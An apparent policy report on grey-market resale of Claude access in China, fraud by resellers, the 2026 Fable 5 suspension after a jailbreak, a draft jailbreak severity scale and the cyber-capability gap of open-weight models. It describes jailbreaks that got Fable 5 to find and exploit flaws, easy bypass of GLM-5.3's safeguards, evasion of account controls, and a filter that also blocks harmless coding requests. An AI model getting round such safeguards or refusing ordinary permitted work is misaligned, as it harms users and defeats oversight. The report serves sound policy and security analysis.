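A station's profit margin can be thin. In an invented example, a station pays $200 for a month's subscription that provides $2,000 worth of usage at API prices. If it sells that usage at 14 cents on the dollar, it takes in $280 and makes an $80 profit while delivering the real model. If the subscription provides only $1,000 worth of usage, the station takes in $140 and loses $60. By billing customers for 50% more usage than they received, it can take in $210 and make a $10 profit instead.

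In the same example, closing accounts quickly hurts the station more than making them harder to open. If Anthropic closes the first account after a week, the station has sold only about a quarter of the month's usage and has earned $70 after spending $200. If each account cost $30 more to open, the station would still make a $50 profit.

Closing accounts quickly does less damage to a station that uses stolen payment cards, because it paid almost nothing for the accounts. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from card fraud. Some of the payment cards may be genuine but nearly anonymous. According to China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026), which summarises an Economist investigation, Chinese users commonly reach Claude and ChatGPT with cards linked to cryptocurrency accounts, and some issuers of these cards barely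 check who their customers are. Some issuers cap payments to certain sellers, so card companies could help enforce a provider's rules.

Stations also profit by cheating their customers. A customer can't see which model answered or how much usage the station recorded, so the station can substitute a cheaper model or inflate the bill. Some overcharging may be accidental, because providers discount text that an account has sent recently, and a station that keeps moving a customer between accounts loses that discount.

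The most disputed source of income is the systematic sale of customers' logs, which Qian marked as unverified. Several Chinese developers told her that selling access merely attracts customers and that the profit comes from the logs. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear source circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but people with ordinary accounts could have made them.

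Others have since supported the claim. Shao Shiwei, a Shanghai criminal lawyer, told 中国新闻周刊 that some people package programmers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. China's Ministry of State Security has also warned that some stations resell user data for training. Neither gave figures. If the claim is right, AI labs are paying for part of the discount. A provider that closed the labs' own accounts could then make the logs more valuable, which could make reseller access cheaper for everyone else.

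### What the customer receives

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany examined what customers of unauthorised resellers receive. They started with papers from two 2024 conferences whose code was public. Of 92 projects that used a model through an API, 21 used at least one unauthorised reseller. The researchers then searched for the same resellers in other projects and identified 17 services and 187 papers that had relied on them. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one had a valid business registration in China.

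The researchers tested three of the 17 services between September and December 2025. They tested eight models on each service, three from OpenAI, three from Google and two from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. None was Claude. They compared each of the 24 combinations of service and model with the official service on several benchmarks. They also tried to identify the model by sending it a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. On servers the researchers had set up themselves, fingerprinting was right 96 per cent of the time.

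Eleven of the 24 combinations, or 46 per cent, failed the fingerprint test, but this is not the share of resellers that cheat, and some of the mismatches are less serious than they sound. Seven of the failures involved American models. In four of those, the answers most resembled a newer or larger model from the same company, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of 2.0 Flash. The other three resembled small Chinese open-weight models, but two of them, sold as GPT-5, scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics test. A small model should have done much worse, so the fingerprint may have been wrong for those two. The evidence against the third, sold as GPT-4o-mini, is stronger because it also did much worse than the real model at mathematics.

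The best-known result, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fall from 83.82 to about 37 per cent on a medical benchmark, came from tests of three services. The model passed the fingerprint test on all three, and the researchers suspect that the resellers supplied the real model but switched off or shortened its reasoning to save money. Qian, however, cited the fall as evidence of model swapping in an audit of 17 services.

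| Service | Average loss in maths and science | Average loss in medicine and law | Combinations with no warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 points | 17.0 points | 0 of 8 |
| E | 2.6 points | 15.7 points | 3 of 8 |
| H | 6.5 points | 14.8 points | 1 of 8 |

Leaked access is therefore often worse than official access, but how much worse depends on the seller and the task. The invented example of 1,000 misusers assumed a quality of 0.8 for the reseller. That figure would be 0.44 based on the medical scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and close to 1 for service E in maths and science. A determined buyer who compares sellers can probably find one that delivers nearly the full model for their task.

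Price is a poor guide to which resellers are faithful. Not all resellers are cheap, and Service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers found no link between price and lost accuracy, and said this refuted the idea that expensive resellers are more faithful. But 24 combinations at three services are too few to support that conclusion. Wu and colleagues tested 20 resellers and found more mismatches among those that undercut the official price, which is weak evidence that cheaper resellers are less faithful.

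Someone who wants to do harm also cares whether a resold model refuses dangerous requests. The researchers sent harmful requests using several known tricks for getting past safeguards, and another AI model scored how harmful the answers were. With the trick that worked best on the official Gemini 2.5 Flash, the harmfulness score fell from 0.90 on the official model to about 0.67 through the resellers. In one test of GPT-5-mini, the score doubled through a reseller, but only from 0.02 to 0.04. On this limited evidence, models bought from resellers aren't generally more compliant, and they are often less capable.

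Customers also face security risks. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told 中国新闻周刊 that her group had tested more than 400 stations. Nine inserted malicious code into their answers, and one broke into a researcher's cryptocurrency wallet. A student might accept that rate of about 2 per cent, but a company with valuable code probably wouldn't. Large Chinese firms therefore have a good reason, besides reliability, to prefer cloud contracts and foreign subsidiaries.

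### How large the trade is

Reports in September 2026 put the number of relay servers at either 10,800 or 80,000. Both figures come from Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic for security purposes. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 servers in eight days of scanning data, and their count later passed 80,000, according to Markovic, who gives no reason for the increase. More servers may have been set up, or the researchers may have found more of the existing ones. The lower figure is easier to interpret because it covers a defined period.

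Neither figure counts businesses or customers. One business can run many servers, and some servers may be private, since Qian found that some Chinese developers build their own stations to keep their code away from resellers.

Team Cymru also studied traffic to a cluster of 304 relay servers in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, about 13 per server. If every server were like these, the first count would imply roughly 143,000 addresses and the second a little over a million. These are only rough guesses, because the researchers didn't choose the cluster at random, a whole office can share one address, and one person can use several.

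Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much data as they received. Team Cymru suggested this might reflect large-scale automated querying but could not see what the requests contained. Ordinary programming could look similar, because coding tools often send large amounts of existing code to get a short answer.

Payment records also give a partial view of reselling. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 reselling services for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026). Forty accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency). The other 60 would not appear in cryptocurrency records, and even the 40 may take much of their money through WeChat and Alipay.

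Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects of having Chinese links rose above normal in the days after an American company released a new model, but it could not confirm why. If buyers were rushing to get the new model, that would suggest the models freely available to them were not good enough. Chainalysis has a commercial interest in showing that cryptocurrency matters to this trade. It also writes that the US government bars people in China from Claude and ChatGPT, although the companies' own terms are the main barrier.

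Counting users would still not show how unevenly they use the models. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of querying Claude 151 million times through about 5,000 accounts to train its own models, according to China Money Network. That is about 30,000 queries per account. Alibaba had not responded. If the accusation is true, one company may have used Claude more than many thousands of students combined.

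### Singapore and Hong Kong

Qian reports that Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026. She puts "surprisingly" in quotation marks, suggesting that many of the users were somewhere else, and says she has herself used Claude from mainland China through a Singapore connection. But Singapore is a rich, English-speaking city with many regional headquarters, so the ranking doesn't show how much of this use came from people elsewhere.

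Neither Singapore nor Hong Kong enforces an American company's list of supported countries. Hong Kong's government enforces United Nations sanctions but not sanctions that another country imposes alone. Singapore's government has said it has no obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It can still prosecute deception under its own laws, and in 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving suppliers about where computer servers would end up.

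That distinction matters for resellers. A station in Singapore that uses stolen cards or forged documents commits ordinary crimes that the police could pursue without taking a position on American policy. A company that resells access under its own name, in breach of Anthropic's terms, faces much less risk. Anthropic could close its account or sue, but only after identifying it.

Stronger action in one or two places would still leave many servers running. Team Cymru found its first 10,867 relays on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them. Some relays, such as the cluster of 304, are in the United States, so American authorities could start with hosting companies there.

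### China's tolerance and the arrests of 2026

For years, China has had grounds to close transfer stations, because its rules require AI services to register and pass a security assessment and most stations have not done so. Qian thought the government had little interest in stopping developers from using good American models, and people sold access to Claude fairly openly on Taobao, one of the country's largest shopping sites.

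In May 2026 a station operator in Shanghai, known online as Guapi, announced that he was closing. Police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to AI models, then released him on bail. He expected a conviction and said he couldn't refund his customers. He had taken in 3,000 yuan in his first month and more than 50,000 in his third, according to 钛媒体's *AI中转站的生死一梦*, an August column on a Chinese technology news site. Another operator, using the pseudonym Tang Ke, told 中国新闻周刊 that he saw competitors shut down as soon as they heard.

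On 8 June the Ministry of State Security issued its warning about the stations. 王 (2026) reported the details for state television in *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记*. The ministry was worried about stolen data, fake models, malicious code and especially Chinese secrets reaching servers abroad. It also said the stations filled a gap in the market, and it listed getting round foreign providers' limits among their attractions. It advised people to choose authorised services and remove sensitive information first.

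China and Anthropic both want fewer unauthorised resellers, but for different reasons. Beijing would presumably accept a registered Chinese reseller that handled data properly, whereas Anthropic would still object to that reseller's customers. Chinese law may nevertheless protect Anthropic's controls. Shao told 中国新闻周刊 that bypassing a foreign platform's login checks could count as breaking into a computer system. She said an operator with 10,000 users and monthly revenue of 500,000 yuan could face three to seven years in prison, and that there was no fully legal way to sell foreign models in mainland China.

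Official figures don't show how many transfer stations the authorities closed. In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that regulators had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps in a national campaign. The campaign's listed targets included false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children, but not transfer stations.

### Whether the arrests cut access or moved it

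According to a 钛媒体 column, unnamed people in the trade estimated that 60 to 70 per cent of the stations that could be found online had disappeared within three months of May. The column says there is no official count.

Many of those stations would have closed anyway. According to the same column, small stations often last one to three months, take their customers' money and return under a new web address. When a security team revisited a group of stations after half a year, more than 70 per cent of the addresses no longer worked. If stations close at a steady rate, losing 70 per cent in six months means losing about 45 per cent in three months. The arrests might then explain only the difference between 45 per cent and the insiders' figure of 60 to 70 per cent. This comparison is rough, partly because the column doesn't give the date of the security team's survey.

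Stations also close when a provider bans their accounts in bulk, so the police weren't the only cause of closures. Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* that Anthropic stepped up its detection of unauthorised access in July.

Some operators changed their business instead of leaving it. Tang Ke's supplier began requiring a business licence, and he was building a new platform that would use authorised models at higher prices. An operator based abroad was moving into tools for making video and images. Liu Hanzhi expected continued demand for a single connection to many models, but thought falling official prices would make it harder to survive on cheap resale alone.

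The trade in American models was still easy to find in the autumn. Team Cymru had counted tens of thousands of relays by late September. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean column about The Information's October report, places the Beijing office building that houses six resellers in Haidian, a district full of universities and technology firms. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) described a market that had "rapidly expanded", though it too summarised someone else's reporting.

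Prices also suggest that most of the supply survived the arrests. The headline on the Korean column gives the price as 10 per cent of the official rate, the same figure Qian reported earlier in the year. If the police had removed most of the supply while demand stayed the same, the price should have risen noticeably. This isn't conclusive, because stations could have hidden a rise by delivering worse models or inflating bills. Still, the arrests probably drove out some careless small operators and made customers more likely to lose their deposits, without making access scarce.

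A longer campaign could achieve more, because Chinese regulators, unlike Anthropic, could press WeChat and Alipay to refuse payments to the stations. Most of the stations Chainalysis surveyed did not accept cryptocurrency, so they depend on ordinary payments. Regulators would do this only if Beijing wanted it, and its warning in June suggests that it cares more about where the data goes.

### The people who gave up

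Nobody has measured how many blocked users stopped trying. Every estimate of the market is based on people who got access, because those who gave up don't connect to a relay or pay a reseller. The CISPA researchers' count of 21 projects out of 92 comes closest to a rate, but their sample included authors in countries with no block, and a researcher who abandoned a project for lack of access would not have published a paper on it.

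The missing figure, the number of people in blocked countries who wanted access, could change the assessment of a restriction. Suppose 150,000 people use transfer stations to reach Claude. If 200,000 people in blocked countries had wanted it, the block turned away a quarter of them. If two million had, it turned away more than 92 per cent. Team Cymru could find the same number of servers in both cases.

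A survey of Chinese programmers could ask what they did when they were blocked and whether they had used Claude before. Anthropic could also count how many customers it lost after each new rule and compare that with the growth in accounts that look like resellers'. Both methods would be imprecise, since some respondents would lie and resellers try to look like ordinary customers. But either would give a better idea of how many people a block keeps out than another count of servers.

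## Rival models and open-weight models as substitutes

People whom Anthropic excludes can also switch from Claude to another model. How much they lose depends on how far that model trails Claude, and a US government order in June 2026 led to an unusually direct comparison.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted organisations. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The ban would also have covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic therefore switched both models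 off for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, calls this the first time a government had caused general access to a model to be suspended.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

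Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the code demonstration reproduced it, including Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which is from Anthropic's cheapest line.

Kimi K2.7 therefore matched Fable 5 on the behaviour that caused the order. A foreign user who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same demonstration from Kimi K2.7.

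Anthropic ran this test while it was trying to get the ban lifted, so it had a reason to want that result. Its post doesn't describe the prompts, and a model can reproduce a demonstration more easily if the tester points it at the right piece of code. The test also covers only the disputed behaviour. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, and blocked users had no equal substitute for that ability, though most of them had never had access to Mythos 5.

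The security executives who protested that the order hurt defenders partly agreed with Anthropic's finding. More than 125 people signed their letter, including Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, and Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of paying researchers to report flaws. They wrote that the models were "not uniquely good at these tasks" and that many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, according to SecurityWeek. If so, the order harmed defenders less than their complaint suggests, and the signatories probably lost more from having their work disrupted than from the drop in ability.

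On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Ordinary users therefore still have harmless requests blocked to prevent something that every other model in Anthropic's test would do.

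The order also made other governments think about how much they depend on American models. In Singapore, the member of parliament Kenneth Tiong asked whether the country needed continued access to frontier AI and, if not, how large a lag it could accept. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), answered that frontier models help with uses such as advanced research and cybersecurity, which make up a small proportion of demand, and that capable models already exist for most other work. It didn't say how large a lag would be acceptable. The ministry expects export controls to keep shaping access and plans to rely on several providers. Using several providers protects Singapore against a decision by one company, but protects it against a US order only if at least one of them isn't American.

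### Scoring a jailbreak against the competition

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google responded to the June dispute by starting work on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published an early draft after Fable 5 returned. The draft scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers give a jailbreak four scores:

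- Capability gain is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, even if it is easy to use and widely known.

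Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given attackers something new and scored as severe. If someone got a model to do the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

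If Anthropic's June test is right, the Amazon jailbreak would presumably score CJS-0 as well. That would be convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale just after losing 18 days of sales over that jailbreak. The comparison is still sensible, and it resembles the clauses in developers' safety policies that account for what rivals have released.

Fable 5's filters use a similar test. They are meant to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Anthropic wants to let it find the rest, because defenders need to find flaws too. As competing models improve, Fable 5 should refuse fewer requests.

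The scale doesn't capture the combined effect of many releases. Suppose ten companies release models that all give attackers the same new help. Once the first few are out, a jailbreak of any of the others scores zero, even though attackers are much better equipped than they were a year earlier. The scale works for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a government couldn't use it to decide whether the industry as a whole had become too dangerous.

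The scale also favours one side of the argument about who causes harm, because a jailbreak scores higher for capability gain if it helps experts as well as novices. If most of the added danger comes from unskilled people gaining abilities that experts have long had, the scale will understate that danger.

### How long Mythos Preview kept its lead

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to vetted partners on 7 April 2026, it expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a comparable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

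The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured Mythos Preview's initial lead over other models. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, completed 16.

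AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 finished the simulated attack in two of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it passed 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. AISI's April report had given Mythos Preview 73 per cent on expert tasks, so a difference of three points means very little. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic's plan had an obvious problem, because GPT-5.5 was already on general release (Willison 2026).

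The public version of GPT-5.5 came with strict safeguards, and OpenAI gave a more permissive version only to vetted security professionals. Mythos Preview's lead lasted about three weeks for programmers who wanted a strong model for ordinary work, but attackers still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

Mythos Preview also improved while its rivals were catching up. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, which is better evidence that it had pulled ahead.

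Open-weight models took longer, but they matter more to an attacker because anyone who downloads one can strip out its safeguards. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Opus 4.6 had performed about as well in February.

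In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, then published them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. The partners' small head start ended permanently once anyone could download the weights.

| Model | How people get it | Time after 7 April | Evidence on how it compared with Mythos Preview |
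|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted, with safeguards | 3 weeks | Roughly level in AISI's tests |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 16 weeks | Clearly weaker: 17 steps on average against 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 4 to 5 months | Close at building attacks, but perhaps weaker overall |

Testers disagree about how good GLM-5.3 is. Anthropic's researchers found that it could build complete attacks on software flaws without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similarly capable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Abdullahi (2026) described the same results a little more cautiously in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. But the research group Epoch AI, which combines many hacking tests into one index, put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six or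 seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

Both findings could be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually strong at building attacks and weaker at the rest of a hacker's work. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Irregular had never recorded a better result from an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

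The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a head start of between three weeks and about five months over capable attackers, depending mostly on whether they could get past OpenAI's safeguards. Even five months is less than the shortest time Anthropic had expected.

It is harder to tell whether attackers did much with the substitutes. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if someone had published Mythos Preview's weights in April. More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence of new kinds of harm. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software was then disclosed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it and unsure that "fine" was the right word. The October disclosures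 are ambiguous evidence, because defenders finding and reporting more flaws would cause the same rush.

A head start has to last until users install the security updates. Software makers often publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study it to work out what was broken. In an Epoch AI experiment reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000. If the head start ends when the programmers finish, anyone with a downloadable model can use the published fixes to find the flaws.

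The most advanced closed models have improved since then. AISI built a harder simulated attack called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had succeeded in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. If OpenAI's safeguards hold, attackers now face a new gap between these models and the open-weight models they can use. The speed at which open-weight models closed the last gap is only a rough guide to how long this one will last.

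### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the latest closed model that an open-weight model can match and counting the months between their releases. Estimates for 2026 are fairly similar.

| Source | Open-weight model | What it measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | Overall ability | 4 on average |
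| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Overall ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| Barry, for Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August) | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI says its four-month average is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 for overall ability, but with Opus 4.6 from February 2026 for hacking. A general index would therefore have understated how useful GLM-5.2 was to an attacker.

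AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in hacking had narrowed to between four and seven months, from between six and ten in most of 2025. Epoch AI later put the lag at six to seven months, which may mean the narrowing had stopped by August. But the two organisations use different tests, so the apparent stop may not be real.

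These figures cover only the time taken to match models that competitors have already matched, so they don't show how long the newest model's lead will last. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 on some test in January, 60 in February and 90 in April, and an open-weight model scores 60 in June. By the usual method, the open-weight model is four months behind, because closed models reached 60 in February. The April model has led for only two months so far, but nobody knows when an open-weight model will reach 90, which could be in August or a year later.

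In June, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had jumped ahead in April. AISI warned that this result didn't predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. A provider that restricts a model after an unusually big advance should probably expect a longer lead than the average gap implies. Mythos Preview had such a lead over open-weight models but almost none over OpenAI, which had made the same advance.

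Average scores can also hide failure at the step that matters most. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's engine into an attack. This looked like steady progress from GLM-5.2's 24 per cent. But the strongest models reached the hardest milestone, running the attacker's own code on the target, on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 reached it on none. If the tasks were a random sample, zero out of 41 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent, still far below that of the strongest models. Kimi K3 was hardly a substitute for an attacker who needs that last step, although it could help with the earlier ones.

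Open-weight models can be much cheaper to run, however. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help if a model fails through bad luck, but not if it lacks the skill. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in the simulated attack than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not the best of its time.

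The safeguards differ even more than the prices. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts using simple techniques, while the same techniques never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic is criticising a competitor here, but AISI and CAISI also found that the Chinese models they tested rarely refused hacking tasks. A criminal may find a model that is six months behind but complies more useful than a better one that refuses.

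Estimates for biology are scarcer. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, and the four-month gap in hacking may not hold in biology. The closest comparison is still from August 2025, when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b nearly tied the company's best closed model, and models have improved a great deal since then.

### How widely people use the substitutes

In August 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) that open-weight models could no longer be dismissed as impressive on tests but little used for paid work. The firm wrote that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and office tasks behind Anthropic's growth, and that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that went through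 OpenAI's API at the end of March.

That comparison doesn't measure market share. OpenAI's API had several months to grow after March, and it doesn't carry ChatGPT traffic. Token prices also vary widely, so a company can process far more tokens and still earn much less. But the figure shows that one company can deliver open-weight models on a huge scale, so customers don't need their own hardware. The big American cloud platforms also rent out models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, as CNAS points out, and they sell closed American models to the same customers.

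On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform well. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

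No provider had blocked these companies. Airbnb can buy Claude, so its choice of a Chinese model suggests that for some of its work the gap between the models is small enough for it to choose on price. The trade in resold Claude access suggests that the gap still matters for other work. A block on Claude would probably do little harm to a travel website and rather more to a software team.

U.S. rules may be widening the difference in treatment between closed and open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but leaves out open-weight ones. OpenAI had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them in July, while a Chinese lab publishing weights faces no such requirement. After Kimi K3 appeared, the White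 House began considering a ban on business use of Chinese models, Dagher reports. A ban could stop companies such as Airbnb from using these models, but criminals would still download them. The House chairs also want stronger American open models, which would give law-abiding companies an alternative to Chinese ones but would also give anyone denied access to a closed model another substitute.

Beijing could reduce the supply of substitutes more effectively than Washington could. China's commerce ministry has reportedly begun consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting transfers of their key training data abroad. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes governments in both countries tightening control over frontier models. If Beijing extended its restrictions from data to the weights of the best Chinese models, blocked users outside China would wait longer for a good substitute,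 and American providers' restrictions would stay effective for longer. This would not affect users inside China or anyone who had already downloaded GLM-5.3.

### How leaks improve the substitutes

A reseller's customer has access to Claude only while the account lasts, but when an AI lab uses leaked access for distillation, everyone who later downloads the lab's model can benefit.

Suppose attackers need a year to find a way around a restriction on Claude, and the best open-weight model would trail Claude by eight months if its developer copied nothing. The restriction then delays the attackers by eight months. If the developer instead uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and finishes its model three months sooner, the delay falls to five months for all the attackers, including those who never tried to get around the restriction.

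In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Lambert estimated that the three labs' exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of R1's training that taught the model to imitate good answers. An equal split of Lambert's total would give each lab 50 to 133 billion tokens, or eight to 21 times the R1 figure. CNAS therefore overstates the difference when it concludes that each lab's share would exceed that figure "by orders of magnitude".

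CNAS describes four ways a lab can use another company's model:

- It can ask the model to write practice problems and examples, and train on them.
- It can trick the model into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, which many American companies hide, and train on that.
- It can have the model remove errors and duplicates from data the lab already owns.
- It can use the model as a judge while training its own, for instance to decide whether a program still works after a complicated rewrite.

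A judge's verdict can be a few words long, so counting tokens may understate how much a lab gains from the last of these.

It is much less certain how much of Chinese labs' progress distillation explains. CNAS argues that firms in such a competitive market wouldn't spend money and effort on it unless it worked. That seems right, but a lab buying answers at a tenth of the official price would find even a modest benefit worthwhile. In Epoch AI's experiments, distillation improved models on particular tests. CNAS concedes that the pattern of Chinese progress fits more than one explanation. Chinese models come closest to American ones in subjects such as mathematics and software. Abilities in these subjects may be easier to copy, but Chinese labs may also have chosen to work on them because customers pay for them.

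CNAS also treats China's small training-data industry as a sign that its labs depend on distillation. Dagher suggests instead that the labs buy their data from American companies. The six leading Chinese labs reportedly spend more than $500 million a year with American suppliers, who build simulated workplaces where a model can practise real jobs. SemiAnalysis wrote in January that access to such products "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. These sales are legal and don't involve Claude, so better enforcement by Anthropic wouldn't affect them.

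The release of Kimi K3 made these arguments more pressing. Its developer, Moonshot, is one of the labs Anthropic accused in February, five months before K3 came out. Claude's answers may have contributed to the model, but neither the timing nor the number of exchanges shows how much, and Moonshot was reportedly also a customer of the American data industry.

Safeguards seem to limit the copying of dangerous skills more than the copying of ordinary ones. Anthropic reported that Z.ai failed to extract Fable's hacking ability and turned to models it judged less protected. Z.ai still released GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking skills, that August. It may have got those skills from the less protected models, from bought data or from its own engineers. Anthropic could have acted on only the first of these, and only where the model was its own.

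## What software export controls show

In the 1990s the American government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its rules bound American companies, but foreign companies sold encryption under their own governments' rules, which were generally looser. Anthropic is in much the same position when it turns away customers that its rivals accept.

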